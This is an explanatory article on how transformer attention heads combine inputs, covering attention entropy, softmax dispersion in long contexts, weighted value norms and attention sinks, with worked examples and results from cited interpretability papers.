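# What diffuse attention over past tokens shows about how transformers combine their inputs

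## What does an attention map show?

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence and, in the form most language models use, predicts what comes next. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for machine translation, and today's large language models descend from that design. Text enters the network as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A time series enters as measurements, with one token per time step. The network's attention heads bring information from earlier positions to the position where it makes its prediction. At each position, a head computes a non-negative weight for every position it can draw on, and these attention weights sum to 1. An attention map is a table of these weights, with one row for each position at which the head computes them.

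Some rows of an attention map put nearly all their weight on one position, which is called peaked attention. Others spread it over many positions, which is called diffuse attention. Many rows fall in between, and attention entropy measures how spread out each row is. Attention maps are popular because a person can take them in at a glance, unlike almost everything else inside a transformer. Vaswani and colleagues already listed easier interpretation as a possible side benefit of their design. How much a map reveals depends on how the model computes the weights and what it does with them.

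### How one head works

Each token first becomes a vector, a list of numbers (512 of them in the original transformer). The residual stream at that position starts as this vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel, with every layer reading from it through a linear map and adding its result back. At any depth, the stream at a position is the sum of the token's initial vector and everything earlier layers have added there.

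A head multiplies the stream vector at each position by three learned matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V, and so gets three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. To fill in one row of the map, the head takes the query q from the current position and compares it with the key k(j) of every position j that it can draw on. With d for the number of components in a key, the steps are:

score: s(j) = q · k(j) / √d

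weight: w(j) = exp(s(j)) / [exp(s(1)) + … + exp(s(n))]

output: W_O [w(1) v(1) + … + w(n) v(n)]

The dot product in the score is large when the query and key point the same way. Vaswani and colleagues divided it by √d because the dot product of two random d-dimensional vectors, with independent components of mean 0 and variance 1, has variance d. They suspected that without the division, a large d would produce scores so large that gradients nearly vanish.

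The softmax turns a list of scores into positive weights that sum to 1. It exponentiates the scores, so a token that scores 1 higher than another gets about 2.7 times as much weight, and one that scores 5 higher gets about 148 times as much. No finite score gives a weight of exactly zero. The causal mask therefore sets the score of every later position to minus infinity, so that a prediction cannot draw on tokens that come after it.

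The head then averages the values using these weights. A fourth matrix, W_O, projects the average back to the width of the residual stream, and the head adds the result to the stream.

A layer has several heads working in parallel, eight in the original model, each with keys and values of 64 components. Vaswani and colleagues wrote that averaging over positions lowers the effective resolution, and they used several heads to counteract this. Their formula joins the heads' results end to end and multiplies them by one large matrix, but Elhage and colleagues show that this is equivalent to running each head separately and adding the outputs.

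A feed-forward network, or MLP, follows the attention heads. It applies a linear map, a nonlinear step and a second linear map. In the original model, the nonlinear step replaces negative numbers with zero. The MLP processes information within each position separately, while attention carries information between positions (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*). The heads and the MLP together make one layer. The original model has six layers in its decoder, the half that generates text, and GPT-3 has 96.

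### Where the weight falls and what moves

Each head has four matrices, which work in two pairs. W_Q and W_K matter only through their product, which gives the score for any two stream vectors. W_V and W_O likewise matter only through their product, which gives what a position adds to the output per unit of weight. Elhage and colleagues call the first pair the QK circuit and the second the OV circuit. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Chris Olah writes that the QK circuit describes where to attend, and the OV circuit describes what information the head reads and writes.

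Elhage and colleagues justify the split with a thought experiment. They imagine running a model once, recording every attention map, and then running it again with those maps held fixed. In a transformer without MLPs, and ignoring a rescaling step called layer normalization, the second run is a linear function of the input tokens because the only nonlinearity was in computing the attention weights.

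An attention map records the outcome of the QK circuit and nothing of the OV circuit, so it can't show by itself how much a head contributes to the link between a feature at one position and a feature at another. A feature here is a direction in the stream that stands for some property. Kamath and colleagues calculate the head's contribution by multiplying the strengths of the two features, an OV term, and the attention weight. If the OV term is zero, the head contributes nothing to the link, even with an attention weight of 0.9.

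An attention map can leave out much of what a head does. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) examined a head in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku that attends, in a poem, from "gleam" back to the line break after "dream". The map shows only a link from a word to a line break. When Luger and colleagues broke the attention score into features, they found that the QK circuit had matched the "ee" sound at the ends of the two lines. The OV circuit copied the line break, which made another line break more likely as the next token.

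Even on the QK side, an attention map is only a summary. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) also divides attention scores into interpretable components and measures the share they leave unexplained. But the softmax sets each position's weight by its score relative to the others, so a position can get a large weight because the other scores are low. Kamath and colleagues name this as a limitation of explaining scores one position at a time.

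### Four tokens by hand

Suppose a head attends to four past tokens, A, B, C and D, whose values are the single numbers 2, 4, 6 and 12. This example omits the current token's own share of the attention to keep the arithmetic short.

If D's score is 5 and the others score 0, D gets exp(5) / (exp(5) + 3), or about 98 percent of the weight, and the output is 11.84, close to D's own value. If all four scores are equal, each token gets a quarter of the weight and the output is the plain mean, 6. The obvious reading works so far, since the peaked row outputs one stored number almost unchanged and the diffuse row outputs a blend from which the original four can't be recovered.

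Now move the peak from D to C.

| Row | A (2) | B (4) | C (6) | D (12) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peaked on D | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.980 | 11.84 |
| Uniform | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 6.00 |
| Peaked on C | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.980 | 0.007 | 6.00 |
| Uneven, little on C | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 6.00 |

The last three rows have very different weights. One is perfectly flat, one is as sharply peaked as the row for D at the top of the table, and one gives C the smallest share of all. Their outputs are identical, so on this input every later layer receives the same number and computes the same result from it.

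The example is contrived because C's value equals the mean of the other three. Real values are vectors, so every component would have to match. This is rarely possible in a short context but is possible in a long one.

The rows give different averages when the input changes. If D's value rises from 12 to 16 and the weights stay fixed, the uniform row gives 7, the row peaked on C still gives about 6.03, and the uneven row gives 7.2. An attention weight is therefore a sensitivity, the amount by which the head's average would shift if the value at that position rose by one and no weight changed. This is information about the computation, but less than people usually want from an attention map, because changing a token in practice also changes its key, and therefore the weights.

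### How position enters

The formulas above don't include a token's position. As Li (2026) states formally in *Position Encoding in Transformers*, shuffling the inputs of an attention layer with no mask or positional signal only shuffles its outputs in the same way. Designers therefore need a source of order, and they have four main options. Learned absolute encodings add a trained vector for each position to the token's vector before the first layer (the original transformer used fixed sine and cosine waves instead, with nearly identical results). Rotary encoding, or RoPE, rotates each query and key by angles proportional to its position, so that position affects the score only through the lag, the number of steps between the two tokens. ALiBi subtracts a penalty proportional to the lag from each score. NoPE adds nothing and leaves the causal mask as the only source of order, which changes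 what diffuse attention looks like. RoPE is now the default, according to *When Attention Goes Blind* (2026).

How a model encodes position affects how to read its attention maps. Absolute position vectors enter the residual stream, so they reach the values too, and a head can average information about positions along with content. RoPE and ALiBi normally act only on the scores. Under ALiBi, part of any increase in attention towards recent tokens comes from the built-in distance penalty, whatever the tokens contain.

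### Pooling or retrieval

Readers of attention maps commonly infer that the model is pooling its history when weight is spread over many positions, and retrieving a particular item when weight is on one position. This inference rests on the textbook premise, found in the monograph *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026), that the weights determine how much each position contributes to the output.

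In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Transformers for Dynamical Systems*, Duthé, Evangelou and colleagues (2025) trained one-layer, one-head transformers to predict the Van der Pol oscillator, a simple system whose state consists of a position and a velocity. The models were given only the position, at five successive times. Across ten training runs per design, the attention weights spread over several past tokens. Duthé and colleagues regard this as what theory predicts, because the oscillator passes through the same position at different speeds, so one position reading doesn't determine the state and a predictor needs several.

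Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) draw a similar conclusion about Qwen3 large language models in *Not All Tokens Learn Alike*. They rank the generated tokens in each response by attention entropy. They describe the lowest fifth as drawing on a few selected positions and the highest fifth as aggregating diffuse context from many. They say their training experiments, which update the model on one group of tokens at a time, test only indirectly whether the attended positions are causally relevant.

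Theory also supports the inference. In *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020) proved that the attention formula is equivalent to the update rule of a modern Hopfield network, a memory model that stores patterns and recovers them from a cue. When one stored pattern is well separated from the rest, a single update retrieves it, with an error that shrinks exponentially as the separation grows. When no pattern is well separated, the weights are close to uniform and repeated updates settle near the mean of all stored patterns. In intermediate cases, the network averages over a cluster of similar patterns.

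So the formula can produce both pooling and retrieval. But the basic Hopfield network matches a cue against patterns and returns a blend of those same patterns, whereas a transformer head matches on keys and returns values. The mathematics of the match doesn't determine what the values contain.

To get from the shape of a row to the claim that the model pools or retrieves, several things have to be true:

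- The row must belong to one head. Li and colleagues average the weights of all heads in a layer before they compute entropy, and under that procedure a dozen sharply peaked heads with a dozen different targets would register as diffuse.

- The positions with weight must hold values that the OV circuit passes on, and the values must differ from each other. An average of fifty near-identical values is hard to tell from a copy of one. Some weight also goes to positions that supply nothing: attention sinks, usually the first token, draw it whatever they contain, and *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) reports that distant function tokens (grammatical words such as "the") hold attention without carrying anything that the query reads.

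- The position must stand for its own token. After the first layer this is doubtful, because earlier heads have already written information from elsewhere into the stream. Luger and colleagues found a head that put 0.87 of its weight on the word "a", looking back from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast". An earlier head had written Zambia-related features onto that "a", copied from the name of a Zambian charity. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08. By the same route a peaked row can deliver a pooled history, if an earlier head did the pooling and left the result at one position.

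- The rest of the model must use what the head writes. Kamath and colleagues had to alter roughly 3 to 10 percent of all heads to change one name-copying prediction. They suspect that later heads step in when earlier ones stop attending, since with the other heads' attention held fixed, fewer than half as many alterations had the same effect.

- The particular shape of the row must matter to the prediction. The table above has three shapes with one output, and inspection of the map alone cannot tell which features of a row the later layers depend on. Finding out takes an intervention, a deliberate change to the weights or values inside the model, followed by a look at whether the prediction moves.

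## How do you tell whether attention is really spread out?

It is hard to tell from a heatmap how diffuse a row of attention weights is. With 100,000 columns, a head that spreads its weight over a thousand tokens and one that spreads it over all of them both look almost blank. Averaged maps are worse, because they can look diffuse even when none of the rows that were averaged is. Softmax also flattens the weights as the context grows, even in a head that learned to pick out one token.

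### Counting positions with entropy

The attention entropy of a row with weights w(1), …, w(n) is

H = −[w(1) ln w(1) + … + w(n) ln w(n)]

where a weight of zero adds nothing. H is 0 when one position holds all the weight, and it reaches its maximum, ln n, when all n weights are equal. The measure is older than today's language models. *Confidence through Attention* (2017) built an "absentmindedness penalty" for machine translation from it, on the conjecture that a confident translator concentrates on one or a few source words.

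The exponential of H is easier to picture. It is an effective number of positions, meaning the number of equally weighted positions that would give the same entropy. In the row (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), the large weight contributes 0.250 to H and each small one contributes 0.230, so H is 0.940 and the effective number is 2.56. Four equal weights give H = ln 4 = 1.386 and an effective number of 4.

Dividing H by ln n gives the normalised entropy, which runs from 0 to 1. It is 0.68 for the first row and 1 for the second. Normalising helps when contexts differ in length, but it can also mislead. If a head always splits its weight evenly over the same ten tokens, its effective number is 10 at any length, but its normalised entropy drops from 0.5 at 100 tokens to 0.25 at 10,000. Anyone who saw only the normalised entropy would wrongly conclude that the head attends to fewer tokens in the longer context.

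Under a causal mask, n also differs from row to row. The tenth token can attend to ten positions and the thousandth to a thousand, so *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models* (2025) divides each row's entropy by the maximum possible for the number of tokens visible to that row. Without this step, early rows look peaked only because they have few visible positions.

An effective number can never be below 1, which gives a simple check on published figures. *Retrieval Mechanisms Surpass Long-Context Scaling in Time Series Forecasting* (2026) reports that normalised attention entropy in PatchTST, a transformer that reads a time series in short segments, rose from 0.952 with 42 segments to 0.989 with 375. It also reports that the effective number, exp(H), fell from 8.3 to 0.1, which is impossible. The normalised values imply roughly 35 effective positions with 42 segments and 350 with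 375.

No single number captures the shape of a row, though. Suppose the first token is an attention sink with half the weight, and the other half is spread evenly over 1,000 other tokens. The effective number is 63, but no group of 63 positions stands out in that row, so it helps to report the largest weight as well.

### Averaging in the right order

Suppose a head puts all its attention weight on a single token in each of five prompts, one step back in the first, two steps back in the second, and so on up to five. Each prompt's row has an entropy of 0. Averaging the five rows by lag gives each lag a weight of 0.2, so the mean row has an entropy of ln 5, or 1.61, and an effective number of 5. The averaged map makes the head appear to pool five tokens, although it attended to only one on each prompt.

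This error is always in the same direction because entropy is a concave function of the weights. The entropy of the average row is at least as large as the average of the rows' entropies, and the two are equal only if all the rows are identical. The gap measures how much the rows differ, and it can be worth reporting too. A head that switches between lags, as in one of the oscillator models, would produce a large gap.

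Entropy should therefore be computed before any averaging, separately for each head, query position, prompt and trained model. Those entropies can then safely be averaged over prompts and comparable query positions. It is better to report heads separately, or at least to show their distribution. *From Rigid to Dynamic* (2026) plots entropy against query position for each head. In some heads the entropy stays below a tiny value such as 0.00001 throughout, while in others it rises and falls with the query, so a mean over both kinds would describe neither.

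Averaging across training runs comes last. Each run starts from different random weights, so head 3 in one run has no particular relation to head 3 in another, and an attention map averaged over runs means very little. It is fine to average a summary figure from each run, with the spread between runs as the error bar. Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi (2026), in *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval*, did this for contexts of 32,000 and 64,000 tokens, averaging within each of three training runs before taking the mean and standard deviation across them.

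Published papers differ on whether to average across heads before or after measuring how spread out attention is. *Attention Dispersion as a Diagnostic Signal for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) computes an entropy for each head, then averages the entropies over the layer. Li and colleagues average the heads' weights first. They also tried keeping only the largest weights or only the first 256 positions, but these variants start from the same averaged weights, so they don't fix the problem with averaging first.

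### Why softmax flattens long rows

A row of attention weights can be diffuse by any correct measure only because the input is long. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (Veličković, Perivolaropoulos et al., 2025) proves this with a short argument.

Let every score in a row lie between m and M, and call the difference M − m the spread, δ. The weight on position k is exp(s(k)) divided by a sum of n exponentials. The numerator is at most exp(M), and each term of the sum is at least exp(m), so

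w(k) ≤ exp(M) / [n exp(m)] = exp(δ) / n

Putting the smallest numerator over the largest sum gives the other side:

w(k) ≥ exp(−δ) / n

If δ stays fixed while n grows, both limits shrink in proportion to 1/n, so every weight in the row goes to zero. Veličković and colleagues call this dispersion. Since no weight exceeds exp(δ)/n, the entropy H is at least ln n − δ, and the effective number of positions is at least n exp(−δ). The normalised entropy therefore tends to 1 as n grows.

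The proof requires the spread of attention scores to stay bounded. Veličković and colleagues show that it does in a transformer with a finite vocabulary and continuous layers, because the token vectors come from a finite set, each feed-forward step maps a bounded region to a bounded region, and averaging keeps vectors inside the region. The proof doesn't apply to ALiBi, because its distance penalty has no limit. The scores of distant tokens keep falling as the context grows, so recent tokens can keep their share of attention.

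Veličković and colleagues trained a small model with one attention head to report a property of the largest item in a set. On sets of up to 16 items, the size used in training, the model was right 98.6 percent of the time, and the head concentrated its weight on the largest item. On bigger sets drawn from the same range of values, the weights dispersed towards uniform, and accuracy fell to 89.7 percent at 128 items, 53.8 percent at 1,024 and 12.4 percent at 16,384. The attention map for a large set therefore looks like pooling, even though the model was trained purely for retrieval and its parameters were the same in every test.

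How much this matters in a language model depends on the spread, δ. Veličković and colleagues measured it by feeding a code file of about 4,000 tokens to two of Google's Gemma models. δ averaged 5.69 in the 2-billion-parameter model and 5.82 in the 7-billion-parameter one. The table gives the upper limit, exp(δ)/n, for those averages and for the extremes.

| Head | Spread δ | Most weight on one token, 4,000 tokens | Same, 100,000 tokens |
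|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, narrowest | 2.28 | 0.24% | 0.01% |
| Gemma 2B, average | 5.69 | 7.4% | 0.30% |
| Gemma 7B, average | 5.82 | 8.4% | 0.34% |
| Gemma 2B, widest | 14.78 | no limit | no limit |
| Gemma 7B, widest | 32.74 | no limit | no limit |

A head with an average spread therefore can't be peaked at 4,000 tokens or at 100,000, where the lower bound on entropy implies at least 297 effective positions in either model. For the heads with the widest spread, exp(δ)/n is greater than 1, so it rules nothing out. Those are probably the heads that retrieve single items, and if so, the lemma is of little use for the heads people most want to apply it to.

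The last column also assumes that the spread measured at 4,000 tokens stays the same at 100,000. It would probably widen somewhat, since a larger sample has more extreme values. For independent, normally distributed scores, the expected range grows with the square root of ln n (Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues, 2025, *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*), which is too slow to keep a row peaked.

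### The margin one token needs

Suppose one of n tokens scores g higher than all the others, which tie. Its attention weight is exp(g) / [exp(g) + n − 1], which equals one half when g = ln(n − 1). The margin required for half the weight is therefore 3.4 in a sentence of 30 tokens, 8.3 in a context of 4,000 and 11.5 in one of 100,000. Each doubling of the context adds about 0.69 to this margin.

Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, derive the general case, in which the irrelevant scores are random. To hold a share p of the weight, the relevant token needs a score of about

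ln n + ln E[exp(X)] + ln(p / (1 − p))

where X is the score of an irrelevant token. The last term is zero for a half share. The middle term is larger than the average of X whenever the irrelevant scores vary, because the few high ones dominate the sum. If they follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2, the margin over the average has to be 2 higher than ln n.

Attention peaks more easily on short inputs, which may be part of why early studies saw so much peaked attention. *From Balustrades to Pierre Vinken* (Mareček and Rosa, 2019) inspected the heads of translation encoders on single sentences and found their attention nearly always very peaked. In any input up to about 300 tokens, a head could put half its weight on one token without exceeding Gemma's average spread.

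In *The First Drop of Ink*, Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) measured attention directly in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a current long-context model, using questions whose answer sits in one passage of a long context. They selected the small fraction of heads that attend most strongly from the question to that passage. In those heads, the passage scored 7 to 10 higher than repeated filler sentences, but only 2 to 3 higher than hard distractors, which were Wikipedia passages on the same topic without the answer.

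A single token needs a margin of 11.8 to hold half the weight among 128,000, so neither figure is enough. A passage of 125 tokens needs a margin of only about 6.9, because the weights of its tokens add up. On the rough assumption that every token in a passage has the passage's average score, the right passage can get at least half the weight against filler, but only between 0.7 and 1.9 percent against 128,000 tokens of hard distractors.

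### Length or competition

The size of that difference suggests that token count is often not the cause. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, separated the effects of length and competing text by hiding a sentence that gives a secret code for some noun, such as "river", in contexts of up to 32,000 tokens. The surrounding text was either neutral (random words, random numbers or one repeated sentence) or made of similar sentences giving codes for randomly chosen nouns. With neutral text, Qwen2.5-1.5B stayed between 96 and 100 percent accurate from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. With competing sentences, its accuracy at the same lengths was between 11 and 21 percent. Most of the drop came from sentences that gave a different code for the same noun.

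Liu also measured the attention weight on the true sentence in the eight heads that attended to it most in a short context. Across five models, this weight was 0.51 to 0.77 with no surrounding text and 0.17 to 0.31 with competing text. Its logarithm explained 35 to 58 percent of the variance in the models' loss on the answer, while the logarithm of the length explained 2 to 8 percent. These are correlations, since Liu did not intervene on the weights, and the models had at most 3 billion parameters. They still complicate accounts such as *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (2025), which reports that accuracy and the weight on the target tokens both fall sharply in longer contexts. Both declines could come from added length or from added competition.

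In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model to name the right document among 256, then tested it on up to 10,000 documents (a million tokens), many of them chosen to be easily confused. They split the output of one late attention layer into the part that came from the right document and the rest. The right document's share fell from 0.91 with 500 documents to 0.01 with 10,000. The output as a whole shrank by only 36 percent, but it had become an average of the wrong documents.

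At first, the scores degraded less than the weights as the number of documents grew. With 2,500 documents, the right one supplied only 0.19 of the output, but at least one of the layer's 16 heads still ranked it first on 51 percent of queries. A head can therefore still match correctly when its attention map is diffuse. With 10,000 documents, at least one head ranked the right document first on only 8 percent of queries, so the matching eventually fails too.

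Very small weights are also hard to measure. Gao and colleagues ran into numerical underflow at 128,000 tokens and used scores instead. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that when the model rounds its attention weights to an 8-bit format, 60 to 120 tokens share each available level, and more do in longer contexts. Rounding preserves the total weight but loses the ranking of tokens within a level, so it is safer to rank tokens by their scores.

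### Sharpening or replacing softmax

Dividing all scores by a temperature below 1 widens the gaps between them and lowers the entropy of the attention weights. Veličković and colleagues proposed an adaptive temperature, which is lower when the row's entropy is high and never rises above 1. They fitted the rule to cases in which the largest item had not received the top score, then applied it to the trained maximum-finding model without retraining. The gains were real but small, with accuracy rising from 53.8 to 57.7 percent at 1,024 items and from 12.4 to 14.0 percent at 16,384. In Gemma 2B, the rule did not work well without fine-tuning, but it helped on nearly all of thirty algorithmic tasks once they fine-tuned the model with it in place. They call the method ad hoc and say that their own theorem still applies to it.

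Gao and colleagues, however, found that a fixed temperature of 0.9 made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct less accurate at every proportion of hard distractors. They attribute this to the model's other parts having adapted to a temperature of 1. Sharper attention is also not necessarily correct. In *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to remember a single bit over long distances. Penalising diffuse attention during training cut errors tenfold but never eliminated them.

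A different remedy multiplies the scores by s ln N, where N is the size of the context and s is a tuned constant. If the right item's original score is higher than a typical other item's by Δ, its weight becomes roughly 1 / (1 + N^(1 − sΔ)), which doesn't vanish as N grows if sΔ is above 1. In the 10,000-document test of Gollapudi and colleagues, this raised accuracy from 0.2 percent to about 17 percent. The weight on the right document rose tenfold but was still only 0.019.

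Entmax replaces softmax with a function that can give a weight of exactly zero. Vasylenko and colleagues write it as

w(k) = [(α − 1) s(k) − τ]₊^(1/(α − 1))

The subscript plus sign turns negative values into zero, τ is the threshold that makes the weights sum to 1, and α, which is greater than 1, controls how readily weights become zero. As α approaches 1, the function becomes softmax. With α = 2 and scores of 2, 1.5, 0 and 0, the threshold is 1.25 and the weights are 0.75, 0.25, 0 and 0. Adding a thousand more tokens with a score of 0 doesn't change these weights, because the new scores are below the threshold. Under softmax, adding the same tokens reduces the top token's weight from 53 percent to 0.7 percent.

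The entropy of an entmax row can't exceed the logarithm of the number of tokens above the threshold, so attention can disperse but doesn't have to. With a fixed α and temperature, a head may instead drop tokens it needs, because longer contexts have a wider range of scores. Vasylenko and colleagues therefore let each head learn how to rescale its scores with length. Their model, trained on sequences of 64 tokens, reached 95.3 percent accuracy on a recall task at 65,000 tokens. But sparse attention can lose its advantage if heads have to share one selection of tokens. *DashAttention* (2026) proves that selecting tokens by pooling softmax weights over a group of heads brings dispersion back.

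### Which baseline to use

You can tell whether length explains a diffuse row by checking the same head on a short input. The maximum-finding head was peaked at 16 items and flat at 16,384, so its flatness came from length. If a head is already diffuse on inputs short enough that it could be peaked, length is not the reason. An input is short enough if ln(n − 1) is below the head's spread. That spread should be the widest the head shows on any input, rather than its spread on the diffuse row, because a head that has learned to average evenly will give nearly equal scores there.

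For a long input, a uniform row of attention weights is a weak baseline, because its entropy, ln n, is the maximum possible and almost any trained head will fall below it. A better comparison is the same head's attention when the same evidence appears in neutral text of equal length. If the row is diffuse there too, the number of tokens is enough to explain it. If it is diffuse only among similar passages, the head either fails to tell them apart or has learned to combine them, and entropy can't show which.

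The neutral filler text has to stay visible to the model. Some researchers have instead hidden it from attention while leaving the gap in the position numbers. Liu found that this lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy by 46 points at 32,000 tokens, while the same filler left visible did not lower it at all. Liu attributes the drop to the absence of such gaps in training.

Comparisons between models need more care, because architecture and training also shift entropy at a fixed length. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) finds that models trained on longer sequences have lower attention entropy at every length tested. In *Cracks in the Foundation*, Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues (2026) trained 26 models of about 7 billion parameters on identical data and measured each head's entropy at positions from 1,000 to 32,000. The models clustered by whether they use QK norm,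 which rescales queries and keys before comparing them. In this set, the models without QK norm had higher entropy and tended to do better on long contexts, though Bertsch and colleagues cite earlier work that found higher entropy with it. A baseline model should therefore have the same training sequence length and the same use of QK norm as the model being studied. It should also have the same positional encoding, because removing positional encoding changes how entropy grows with length.

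None of this matters much for the smallest models. The oscillator models of Duthé and colleagues take five tokens as input at a time, so a margin of 1.4 is enough to put half the weight on one of them. When such a model spreads its attention, the length of the input doesn't explain it.

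## Which of the attended positions contribute anything?

Attention entropy measures how widely a head spreads its weight, but not what the head picks up at each position. A head can put most of its weight on one position and get almost nothing from it. This is normal in large language models. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo et al., 2025) reports that almost 80 percent of all attention in a typical prompt to Llama 3.1 405B goes to the start token. This token is a fixed marker at the beginning of the text, so it carries no information about that particular text.

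### Weight times value

The head's output is the sum w(1) u(1) + … + w(n) u(n), where u(j) is the projected value W_O v(j). In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) proposed measuring a position's contribution by the length of its vector in this sum, w(j) ‖u(j)‖, called the weighted value norm.

Here is a row over three tokens where it reverses the ranking by weight:

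| Token | Weight | Projected value u | Length of u | Weighted value norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | (0.06, 0.08) | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| B | 0.2 | (2, 0) | 2 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.1 | (0, 6) | 6 | 0.60 |

The output is (0.442, 0.656). Without A's term it would be (0.4, 0.6), which is nearly the same, although A holds 70 percent of the weight. Without C's term it would be (0.442, 0.056).

The weighted norm can also be misleading because it ignores direction. Suppose C's projected value were (−4, 0). B would then add (0.4, 0) and C would add (−0.4, 0), so they would cancel and the whole output would come from A, even though B and C would still have the two largest weighted norms. A small norm is therefore good evidence that a position adds little to the head's output, but other positions may cancel the contribution of a position with a large norm.

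Kobayashi and colleagues applied the measure to BERT, a transformer that reads text in both directions, on 992 passages from Wikipedia. Earlier work had found that BERT's heads give large weights to separator tokens and punctuation, but the weighted norms of these tokens were generally small. For the separator, weight and value length had a rank correlation of −0.69, so the heads that attended to it most tended to give it the shortest values. For ordinary tokens, the correlation was only −0.06.

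Value lengths also vary among ordinary tokens, though less dramatically. In an average head, their standard deviation was 22 percent of their mean, which will rarely change a clear ranking by attention weight. Common words tend to have shorter values (the rank correlation between a word's frequency rank and its value length was 0.75), but frequency had almost no relation to attention weight. When attention looks evenly spread over a sentence, the rare words can therefore contribute more than the common ones.

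There is also some evidence that the norms are more informative than the weights. In a German-to-English translation model, Kobayashi and colleagues matched each English word to the German word with the highest score. In the best layer, the error rate against human alignments was 29.8 percent with weights and 25.0 percent with weighted norms. A dedicated alignment program, fast_align, had an error rate of 28.4 percent. This tests whether the scores agree with human judgement about translation, which is not quite the same as testing whether they accurately reflect the model's computation.

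### How attention sinks came to light

Researchers had noticed heads attending to apparently useless tokens by 2019, but the name "attention sink" comes from an engineering failure. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, wanted to run language models on endless text without storing every past key and value. The obvious method, keeping only the keys and values of the most recent tokens, gave Llama-2-13B a perplexity of 5,158 on a long book when they kept 1,024 tokens. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better. Keeping the first four tokens of the book and the most recent 1,020 reduced it to 5.40.

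The opening words of a book can't matter much to a sentence tens of thousands of tokens later. Xiao and colleagues confirmed this by replacing the first four tokens with line breaks, which gave a perplexity of 5.60. The model needed something at the start to absorb attention. Softmax forces the attention weights to sum to 1 even when nothing in the context is relevant, and the first tokens are a convenient place for the surplus weight because every later position can attend to them.

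Sinks appear early in training and in very small models. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) counted a head as having a sink if it gave the first token more than 0.3 of its attention weight on average. By this measure, 99 percent of heads in LLaMA3-8B had a sink on natural text, and 91 percent did on random tokens. When they trained their own models of about 60 million parameters, sinks emerged between steps 1,000 and 2,000.

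### How GPT-2 builds its sink

GPT-2 computes each query as W_Q x + b, where x is the stream vector and b is a learned query bias vector that is the same for every token. The score for position j is the dot product of the query and that position's key, k(j), so it includes the term b · k(j), which doesn't depend on the token the query comes from. If one position's key points in the direction of b, that position will get a high score for every later token.

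*A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) traces how the first position gets such a key. The first layer's MLP turns the learned position vector for position 1 into a signal in which three components are each more than 15 standard deviations from the average. In later layers, W_K maps this signal to a key aligned with the query bias. The corresponding signals at all other positions give keys that tend to point away from the query bias.

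They tested the account by intervening on the 124-million-parameter GPT-2, using 300 inputs of 40 tokens drawn from ordinary language, mathematics and code:

| Intervention | Average weight on position 1 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Set the query bias to zero | 0.251 |
| Give position 1 the position vector of position 2 | 0.017 |
| Set the first token's own embedding to zero | 0.561 |
| Swap the MLP-processed signals of positions 1 and 2 | 0.035 |
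| Swap the raw position vectors at the same point | 0.557 |
| Zero the three matching columns of W_K | 0.367 |
| Zero three random columns of W_K | 0.563 |

The controls make this convincing, because erasing the token's identity has no effect on the sink, while changing its position signal nearly eliminates it. But the query bias doesn't fully explain the sink, since 0.251 is still far more than an equal share among 40 tokens.

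This circuit can't be universal either. Ran-Milo and colleagues point out that sinks also occur in models without query biases, without MLPs or without positional encodings. In LLaMA3-8B, Gu and colleagues found that the first token's key is unusually short but points in nearly the same direction as the queries, which is enough to give it a high score. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) reports that a sink forms at the first position within two layers even when the start token is removed. In another experiment in that paper, blocking a mid-sequence token from attending to anything earlier turned that token into a sink. The first token is always in this situation because of the causal mask, so it can stand out without any explicit position signal.

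### A way for a head to do nothing

An attention head that responds to a specific token needs somewhere to attend when that token is absent. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the start token. In the example they plot, the start token's value vector is the shortest and the apostrophe's is the longest. The head therefore writes a large update when the previous token is an apostrophe and a very small one otherwise.

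The need for a default comes from the normalisation in softmax. Gu and colleagues tested this by training small models that replaced the exponential in softmax with a sigmoid, which maps any score to between 0 and 1. When they still divided the results by their sum, 30 percent of heads had a sink, compared with 18 percent under softmax. When they left out the division, so that a head could give every token a weight near zero, only 0.4 percent of heads had one. The loss was about the same in all three cases. At one billion parameters, the version without division also had almost no sinks, with a slightly higher loss (3.10 against 3.07).

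They also gave each head an extra learned key whose value they fixed at zero. The sink moved from the first token to this key in every head that had one, and the model predicted text as well as before. When they instead fixed the length of the extra value vector at 20, most heads stopped attending to the extra key, and many attended to the first token again. The heads evidently need a position that can receive attention weight without changing the output.

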